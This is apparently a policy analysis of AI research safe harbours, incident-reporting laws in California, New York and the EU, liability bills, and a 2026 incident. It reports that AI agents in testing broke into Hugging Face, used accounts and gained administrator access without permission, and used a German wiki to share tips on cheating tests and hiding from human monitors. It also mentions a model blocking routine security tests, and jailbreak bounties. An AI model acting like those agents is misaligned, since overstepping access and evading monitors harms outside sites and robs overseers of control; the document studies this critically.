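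The comparison has limits, because security researchers can often test software on their own machines, where nobody else pays for the testing or can cut off their access. The copyright exemption for security research requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's permission, so it wouldn't help much with testing a model on a company's servers.

HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws, has tried to extend the software approach to AI. In January 2026 it launched a standard promise that any company can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith AI researchers and to support them if somebody else sues (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Under HackerOne's published terms, researchers may not count as acting in good faith if they demand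 payment before revealing a flaw or copy a model to build a competing one. The promise covers only the company's own systems, so a shop whose chatbot runs on another company's model can't authorise tests of that model.

### What developers had adopted by late 2026

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of seven major developers offered outside researchers comprehensive protection in early 2025. But OpenAI had widened its safe harbour after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, and Anthropic had started paying for certain jailbreaks after the proposal was published. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026).

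| Developer | What it offers | Main limits | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal protection for research on model flaws and some academic safety research; a safety bounty | The bounty excludes general ways around content rules that have no clear safety impact | 2024–2026 |
| Anthropic | Payment for novel jailbreaks that work broadly in high-risk fields; a disclosure policy for security flaws | Security testers must do only what is needed to prove the flaw, and coordinate publication with the company | 2024–2026 |
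| Google | A bounty and legal protection for security research | The bounty covers three of four types of prompt attack, and content problems go elsewhere | 2025–2026 |
| Meta | A bounty and legal protection for security research | Meta decides who is acting in good faith | 2025 |
| Cohere | Permission to stress-test and attack its models | No explicit legal promise | 2025 |

Companies pay bounties for the flaws they want to hear about, but a safe harbour should also protect people who find flaws the company doesn't want to hear about. Someone studying political bias, for example, may get no money from any of these programmes but still need to know that the company won't close their account.

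### Telling every affected developer

Some flaws affect several companies' models, but a researcher who reports one to OpenAI can't be sure that Google will hear about it. In 2025 Longpre and other researchers proposed coordinated flaw disclosure. Researchers would file standard reports, developers would accept reports of a wide range of flaws and protect the people who found them, and a shared centre would pass each report to everyone affected.

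In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a version of the reporting system. They first surveyed 12 existing channels, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three channels accepted anonymous reports. They saw little sign that developers pass reports to competitors. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

A report to FLARE-AI works as follows:

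1. The researcher says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the system directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be illegal.
2. The form asks for the details that matter for that kind of flaw. Only six fields are compulsory.
3. The system writes a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models affected.
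4. The researcher chooses who gets it, or downloads the report and sends it to nobody.

This raises fewer antitrust concerns than sharing between companies, because an outsider who warns five developers at once isn't their competitor and the developers don't need to agree on anything. But each additional developer told about an unfixed flaw makes a leak more likely. Longpre and colleagues reduce this risk by not storing reports centrally. They tested early versions with security researchers but haven't yet measured whether the system produces more reports or faster fixes.

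### Could malicious users hide behind the protection?

A promise not to sue gives criminals very little protection, because criminal law still applies and researchers must be able to show afterwards that they followed the rules. Someone who used a jailbreak to run a scam could hardly claim to have reported it promptly and avoided harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, also argues that protection should depend on specified conditions and never amount to blanket immunity.

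Protection from suspension is riskier because the model keeps answering while an account stays open, and a later review can't take back instructions for making a pathogen. Some adversaries will find flaws on their own, but a published jailbreak would also help many less capable people who wouldn't. Klyman and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway.

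Developers also can't reliably identify honest testers from their behaviour. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic blocked some biology researchers who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work, although it didn't know whether they meant harm. Good-faith testers do similar things. Southen kept opening new accounts after being banned, and many jailbreaks disguise a harmful request as role-play.

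The alternative is to vet researchers before they start. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, non-profits or the National AI Research Resource vouch for researchers and give them access keys. The developer could trace any misuse to the organisation that issued the key, so the organisation would have a reason to be careful about whom it vouches for. This would also stop companies from choosing only friendly researchers, unless they accepted keys only from friendly organisations.

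OpenAI itself screens applicants for tests of biological risk. They give their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some secrecy is sensible for biology, but a company that picks the testers and can restrict what they say afterwards has a lot of control over what the public learns.

Appeals are the other option, but they work badly at high volume. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number appealed. These figures cover all users, so they don't show how many researchers lost their accounts, but a researcher whose appeal is one of 398,000 may wait a long time. A separate queue for registered researchers would be a cheap improvement.

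The amount of screening should depend on the danger. Researchers should not need a university's backing to test whether a chatbot invents court cases. Advance checks are reasonable for work on biological weapons and serious hacking, and they can expand honest users' access as well as restrict it. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 model blocked many routine security tests until the company had better ways to limit them to trusted users.

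### The RISE Act: immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses their product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The conditions appear in the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025). Before release, a developer would have to provide:

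- A public model card, which describes the sources of training data, the tests and their results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards.
- A public model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. These include the hidden prompt it receives before a user's question, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate its answers.
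- Clear documentation for professionals on known limitations, ways the product fails and suitable uses.

The developer could remove trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. But the bill assigns no agency to check those justifications, so an improper redaction might be discovered only in a lawsuit.

Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool to calculate a dose, and the tool gets it wrong.

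| What happened | Would the bill protect the developer from a lawsuit? |
|---|---|
| The doctor relied on the tool and the developer had met the conditions | Yes |
| The patient asked a chatbot directly, with no doctor involved | No |
| The developer was reckless or knowingly misrepresented the tool | No |
| The developer discovered a serious new fault, failed to update its documents within 30 days, and the omission caused a later injury | No |
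| The injury happened within those 30 days | Yes, unless the developer's conduct was reckless or deliberate |

Where the bill doesn't protect the developer, the patient would still have to win under ordinary law. The 30-day period looks too long for medicine. A developer that learned on March 1 that its tool miscalculated children's doses could wait until March 31 to update the documents and still argue that it was immune from liability for an injury on March 20.

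The bill would have taken effect in December 2025, but PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still before the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Would the disclosure be worth it?

Lummis argued that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" and that professionals would remain responsible for their advice (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). There is a decent economic argument for this. If doctors have to pay for an AI tool's mistakes, they will pay less for an unsafe tool, so its developer still loses money by selling it. In Tsoy's model of an AI provider and its business customers, moving liability between them changed only the fee. Publishing a tool's limitations should help doctors judge what it is worth.

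However, a doctor who used the tool carefully and could not have spotted the error may not be liable either. The injured patient would then have nobody to sue, and the developer would not bear the cost through lower prices. A single clinic also has little power to bargain with a frontier developer.

The disclosures would be useful but fairly limited. Developers already publish model cards, and the bill would measure a card's quality against industry standards and what other companies publish, so the standard would be low if they all publish little. Disclosure of the hidden prompts and the instructions to raters would be more useful. Developers would have to warn professionals of new failures, but the bill doesn't require individual incident reports or records of attempted misuse, which are the kinds of safety data that companies have the most reason to withhold.

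### The Treasury Secretary's refusal

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15, 2026 that the government should not exempt AI companies from liability. He said the best guarantee of safety was for the companies to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later he again opposed an exemption and said the companies could slow down whenever they wanted (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

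Bessent was responding to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, but according to Bracken, Amodei's plan asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That sounds like an antitrust exemption, which would still let people sue over harm. The criticism better fits OpenAI's earlier support for an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms.

Bessent is right that liability makes companies more careful, but it is a poor safeguard against the worst outcomes. Bessent's own example was a lab that warns of a 10% chance of an extinction-level event. Nobody would survive such an event to sue the lab, and even a smaller disaster could cost more than a company can pay.

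### Protecting the report or excusing the harm

Congress could encourage disclosure without making companies immune from lawsuits. A law could let injured people sue as before but bar them from using the company's own incident report as evidence. This would be closer than immunity to the protection for pilots who report mistakes, which waives some penalties but does not stop lawsuits.

Suppose an AI agent destroys a client's records, causing a loss of 100. The client has a 40% chance of winning in court with its own evidence and a 70% chance if it can also use a report the developer filed.

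| Rule | Developer's expected damages if it files | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 70 | 40 |
| The client can't use the report as evidence | 40 | 40 |
| Filing gives the developer immunity | 0 | 40 |

Filing a report leaves the developer 30 worse off without protection, no better or worse off under the evidence rule, and 40 better off with immunity. Once an accident has happened, immunity is therefore the better way to get a report.

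Immunity can weaken a developer's incentive to prevent an accident. Say the accident had a 50% chance of happening, and a safeguard costing 15 would have prevented it. The safeguard is worth buying because the expected loss without it is 50. Under the evidence rule, a developer without the safeguard expects to pay half of 40, or 20, so it spends the 15. If it knows that filing a report will make it immune, it expects to pay nothing and has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, except to keep its customers. Excluding reckless companies from immunity would help only if a court considered it reckless to skip the safeguard.

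American hospitals already have a version of the narrow rule. Under a 2005 law, the reports they prepare for patient safety organisations are generally confidential, and people who sue can't obtain them, but they can still obtain the patient's medical records. An AI law would need the same distinction. If it also protected the underlying logs and emails, a company could hide damaging evidence by attaching it to a report.

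The evidence rule still gives the developer no reason to file a report, so it would probably have to be combined with a legal duty to report, or with access to other companies' reports.

The RISE Act gets these protections backwards. It would block many claims by injured clients, but it has no rule against using a developer's published documents in the remaining lawsuits. A developer worried about those lawsuits would have good reason to describe its model's limitations as vaguely as the law allowed.

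## Laws that require AI incident reports and keep them confidential

A safe harbour reduces the legal risk of reporting an incident, but the company still decides whether to report it. California and the European Union require companies to report some serious incidents, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. All three keep the reports confidential. Companies still don't have to report many near misses, and no authority has to share the lessons with other developers.

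### The three sets of rules

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of SB 53's definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply.

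The comparison below relies mainly on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
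| What counts | Mostly events that have already caused injury or catastrophic harm | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights; the Code adds serious security breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
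| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
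| Trade secrets | Reports exempt from public records requests; the state must weigh secrecy before passing them on | Reports exempt; the office may weigh secrecy | Confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act |

Both states also require developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours about incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report, though smaller ones are also legally required to do so.

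The two states define a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person is injured or dies as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.
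- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or dies.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Under California's SB 53, deception by a model is the only type of incident that companies must report even if it causes no injury or damage. Late amendments narrowed the other categories to actual harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. If thieves copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would have nothing to report until somebody got hurt. Under the European Code, it would have to report the theft within five days.

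The Code's other deadlines are two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The AI Act still requires developers that don't sign the Code to report "without undue delay". Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025. Signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission's draft guidance on incidents is of little help to non-signatories, because it covers a separate duty for high-risk AI systems (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*).

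### How confidentiality works in California

California exempts incident reports sent to Cal OES from public records requests, so journalists and rival companies can't obtain them that way. The exemption also covers reports from employees and the summaries that large developers must send, usually every three months, about catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The Legislature reasoned that publishing this information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

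The state can share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and relevant state agencies. It must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

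This right to redact doesn't apply to incident reports, but developers hardly need it there, because the state's form has to cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly summary of anonymised and combined incidents for the Legislature and the governor. Because there are so few developers, a description detailed enough to be useful may identify the company, but other developers would learn nothing from a count alone.

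Confidentiality also covers only the state's own files. SB 53 has no rule against an injured person demanding the company's copy of a report in a lawsuit or using it as evidence. The European Code gives companies a little more reassurance, since signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". But the facts in the report could still help someone who sues.

### One weapon case under three laws

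Suppose a large developer discovers on March 1, 2027 that its model gave a user expert help with making a nerve agent. The company sells the model in both states and in Europe, and has signed the Code. Its reporting duties depend on what the user did next.

| Outcome | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrest the user before anyone is hurt | Probably no report | Probably no report | No incident report, but a near miss to record |
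| An attack kills three people | Unclear | Unclear | Report by March 11 |
| An attack kills 60 people | Report by March 16 | Report by March 4 | Report by March 11 |

The model's help created a catastrophic risk even if nobody was hurt, but the two states require a report only after such a risk has caused harm. The 24-hour rule probably doesn't apply even if the user is still at large, because it also covers only critical safety incidents. A court might interpret the law more broadly, since SB 53 requires a liberal interpretation. Most developers would presumably call the police anyway, but the law should not rely on that.

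Under the Code, the same event is a near miss, meaning a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If a serious incident happened later, the developer's report on it would have to include any near misses that seemed connected. The developer should also consider the discovery when it next assesses the model's risks.

If the weapon killed three people, lawyers in California and New York could plausibly read the law in two ways. A catastrophic risk may materialise only when the harm passes the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Alternatively, the risk may be that the weapon could kill that many, so any deaths it caused are enough. The loss-of-control category wouldn't settle the matter, because the model did what the user asked.

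After 60 deaths, the developer would have to report everywhere. The attack would already be in the news, so the important new fact would be the model's involvement. The developer would send the states a short description and give the AI Office an account of the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the company's response, followed by updates every four weeks. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, would have to explain the root cause, including the user's inputs and how the safeguards failed.

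Other developers could learn most from that final report, because the same prompts might work on their models. But the Code doesn't require the AI Office to share it with them, and the state laws don't require anyone to write one.

### Does compulsion make silence more expensive?

A law that requires companies to report AI incidents can penalize them for not reporting, and keeping the reports confidential reduces the harm they risk by filing. This is a good argument for mandatory reporting, but the penalty has to be large enough that companies are better off reporting.

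Suppose again that a regulator uncovers one hidden incident in four. A large developer that hides an incident then faces an expected penalty of $250,000 under SB 53's maximum fine. A serious incident could easily cost more than that in lawsuits and lost customers, so a company that looked only at the fine might stay silent. New York's $3 million fine for repeat violations raises the expected penalty to $750,000. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European fine is €300 million, so the expected penalty is €75 million.

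Legislators in both states originally considered much higher fines. According to the Assembly's analysis, the late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*).

But the calculation probably understates the value of a legal duty. A company caught hiding a deadly incident would lose far more in reputation than in fines, and most corporate lawyers won't advise a client to break a clear law just because the penalty is small. They are more likely to look for a reading of the law in which the company has nothing to report, so the definition of an incident may matter more than the size of the fine.

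### Narrow definitions and defensive reports

In summer 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California said the event didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The governor's office told Mission Local, which published Pho's article, that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

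OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen the law, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. One proposal would require developers to monitor their most capable models for possible serious incidents during training and testing, according to Sizov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. This would make it harder for a company to avoid filing reports by not looking for incidents. It would help less if the law didn't also define incidents more broadly, because a company might find a problem that it doesn't have to report.

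Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law should focus on demonstrated risks while experts still disagree about what counts as dangerous behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum also warns against broad definitions, which it says would produce so many reports that officials might miss the important ones. It wants companies to share near misses voluntarily, and it objects to rules that could require a company to report a problem to the government because it told other companies about it.

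Worrying about too many reports seems premature when only a handful of companies have to file. NASA receives thousands of aviation reports a month and, despite its backlog, still finds hazards worth an alert. The Forum is right that companies will share less if every conversation creates paperwork. But developers can learn about a danger from near misses before anyone dies, and if sharing them is entirely voluntary, companies again have an incentive to keep quiet.

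The Forum also says that tight deadlines can lead to unreliable reports, because a company may not know the cause of an incident within days. Under the Code, companies sensibly report basic facts first and the cause later. California lets developers amend a report but doesn't require it. A cautious lawyer could therefore file one vague paragraph and never add to it, especially since the developer must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a plaintiff might quote that explanation in court.

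New York's law has better wording on when the reporting period starts. A developer in California could argue that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until it had finished a long internal investigation. In New York, the 72-hour period starts once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

### Small firms and overlapping rules

Fixed costs such as lawyers and monitoring staff are harder for small companies to bear. The American laws mostly avoid this problem because a company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations is rarely small. New York exempts universities when they do academic research. It also requires large developers to share the cost of running the new office, so start-ups and taxpayers don't pay for it.

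The European threshold is ten times lower. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for a company to show that its model isn't at the frontier. The Code also allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, including exemptions from some reporting.

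A high threshold also means that a small company could train a dangerous model with less computing power, perhaps by distilling a larger one, and have no duty to report incidents. California recognised this in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

The overlap between these laws is inconvenient but so far manageable. In the case with 60 deaths, the developer would have to meet three deadlines and report to three recipients. It could write one thorough report for New York's deadline and adapt it for the others, since the two states use nearly identical definitions. The burden will grow if more states pass laws with different definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of how California should implement SB 53, says that Illinois already has a similar framework.

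### What developers have filed and who learns from it

As of early December 2026, the public can't tell whether these laws have produced any incident reports. California's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains how developers and members of the public can submit reports but gives no totals. New York's reporting requirement hasn't taken effect, and there is no known public count for the European Union.

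California's first summary should at least give the number of reported incidents. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few incidents happened, that few met the definition, or that companies hid them. Cal OES could make the number more useful by also publishing how many reports it received from the public and how many of those it judged outside the definition.

Even a good annual summary would go to politicians and could arrive up to a year late. New York's first summary isn't due until January 2028, and many of the models involved will be out of use by then. NASA's analysts can send a warning without waiting for an annual report.

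Either state could do something similar. If a developer reported a set of prompts that defeated its safeguards, the recipient could privately describe the technique to other developers without naming the company. SB 53 doesn't list developers among the recipients of incident reports, so California might have to amend the law or write separate warnings that don't reveal the reports. New York has more freedom because its office can write rules on "post-critical safety incident information" and on plans for sharing. The office could require developers to explain what they learned from an incident, and could then pass that explanation on.

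For now, other developers depend on voluntary channels such as the Forum for warnings. After the nerve agent attack, a developer could meet every legal deadline without telling its rivals about the prompts, leaving their models open to the same attack.

### Whistleblowers as a check on silence

Outsiders can't notice a missing confidential report the way they can notice a missing public document. In September 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI regulation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on journalists,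 whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made the report monthly updates, and inform officers and directors every quarter.

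This protection covers more than the reporting duty does. If police arrest the user before anyone is hurt, the developer may have no duty to file a report. But a member of its safety team could still tell the attorney general if the model remained dangerous.

The main weakness is how few people qualify for the law's new protections. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), and the Assembly's analysis notes that contractors are no longer covered. An engineer outside the safety team can rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but a near miss may not be a violation. That engineer therefore has the least protection when reporting near misses, which are the events developers can most easily keep to themselves. The new protections also don't cover disclosures to the press.

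New York's amended Act has no whistleblower section. European law protects workers who report breaches of the AI Act, but the experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter still saw gaps and recommended a dedicated, anonymous channel. The Commission opened one in November 2025. Its value will depend partly on whether the relevant employees, most of whom work in California, know about it and feel safe using it.

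### Would Congress replace the state laws?

Federal law can override, or "pre-empt", state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have blocked state laws regulating the development of AI models for three years. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Violating the draft's safety requirements could have cost up to $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could have cost 30 times as much as one under SB 53.

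ARI's president, Brad Carson, called pre-empting state laws a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. This objection is strongest while the federal rules are untested, since states would have to wait three years to fix a weak definition. The White House has instead issued an executive order that aims to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

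By early December, the leading proposals in Congress had moved away from pre-emption. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, described three major bills on frontier AI, including a revised one from Trahan. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed.

Congress could reduce duplication without abolishing the state duties. Both states can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter, although New York would still ask for a copy of each report. Developers could then file once under a common definition. Congress could also require the federal recipient of the reports to warn other developers. Neither state's law now requires such warnings.

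## The 2026 Hugging Face incident: what was disclosed, when and to whom

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI told the public a day after it linked the break-in to its models. But it had missed warning signs since May, and it did not disclose a related episode on a German website until Reuters reported it in September. No American law clearly required OpenAI to report either event, so its choices are fairly good evidence of how much companies will disclose voluntarily.

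### From the first warnings to the September disclosures

The reasons in the last column are mostly inferences, since companies rarely explain why they disclose something.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who found out | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and getting online without permission | That team | Routine observation |
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the same kind of activity | On-call staff | Automatic monitoring |
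| July 6 | OpenAI reports a software flaw that its agents had exploited | JFrog, the software's maker | Security custom |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | The public | Reputation, and a duty to warn users |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the break-in to its own tests | Hugging Face | Both companies held matching evidence |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes its first public statement | The public | Reputation |
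| July 28 | OpenAI says its agents also used accounts on four other services | The public; OpenAI was also notifying the services | Press and industry pressure, security custom |
| Late July | Anthropic and Meta disclose similar events | The public | Probably reputation |
| August 4 | OpenAI describes further events during tests by outside partners | The public | The partners had found them |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | The public | A promise OpenAI made under pressure |
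| September 5 | OpenAI confirms the German website episode | The public | Press reports |
| September 7 | The European Commission confirms it has an incident report on that episode | The public | Press questions; EU law probably prompted the report |

The warnings in May and June stayed inside OpenAI. According to its technical report, on-call staff decided in June that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal server. OpenAI made some repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the outage didn't know what another team had seen in May or why it mattered.

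OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's own agents had stored. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI deserves credit for going public the next day, though it had little choice once Hugging Face held the same evidence. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that the statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He has a point, since the statement stressed how capable the models were. But according to thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, OpenAI had published an account of unrelated alignment problems in another internal model the day before. Nobody outside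 the company seems to have forced that disclosure.

OpenAI disclosed more details under pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding a fuller account, and on July 24 OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date for it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. On July 28 OpenAI added the four other services to its original statement, along with "a few accounts" that agents had accessed during other tests.

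Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On August 3, UK AISI told OpenAI about 19 events in which models had gone beyond the limits of a test. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest another company's. OpenAI published this information the next day, along with an incident that the security testing firm Irregular had reported to it on July 29. Testing contracts may have required UK AISI and Irregular to notify OpenAI, but OpenAI doesn't mention any such terms.

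### The German wiki

In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective showed that AI agents had taken over DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site about programming. Over about two months, the agents made more than 15,000 edits to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

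Days later Fortune (2026) reported 12 more affected websites, which outside researchers had again found before OpenAI disclosed them.

OpenAI explained that it had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident because the break-in compromised its own and other companies' systems. It considered the wiki case an example of misalignment, like others it had already described, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI said the industry had no standard for disclosing misalignment and promised to publish a framework within weeks.

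The distinction has some basis, because security teams have had decades to work out whom to tell about a stolen password, and nobody has worked out whom to tell when agents fill up a wiki. But it suited OpenAI to put the wiki in the category with no rules. The wiki's owners and moderators were also outsiders who had to clean up after OpenAI's agents, whatever the company called the problem. The distinction had already caused trouble inside OpenAI, where the team that saw strange behaviour in May didn't get its warning to the people responsible for security.

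### What OpenAI told the authorities

OpenAI seems to have told European officials more than American ones. The unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on July 31 that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. The sourcing is weak, but the claim is consistent with the Commission's later confirmation that it had a report on the wiki.

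US Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI on August 10 to ask, among other things, whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency. OpenAI replied on August 31. On September 2, three days before OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode, Casar (2026) sent a second letter complaining that OpenAI had not named any such body in its reply. He also said OpenAI still hadn't disclosed how many times its models had got online without permission, or how many times in the past year an internal model had gone beyond its authorised limits.

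### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study how its agents had behaved. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research. They set out their terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI had restricted access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't run it.

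OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out the first warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators answered seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour. They had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. METR had recently published a description of what such an investigation should cover, and the agreement omitted three of the topics it listed: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

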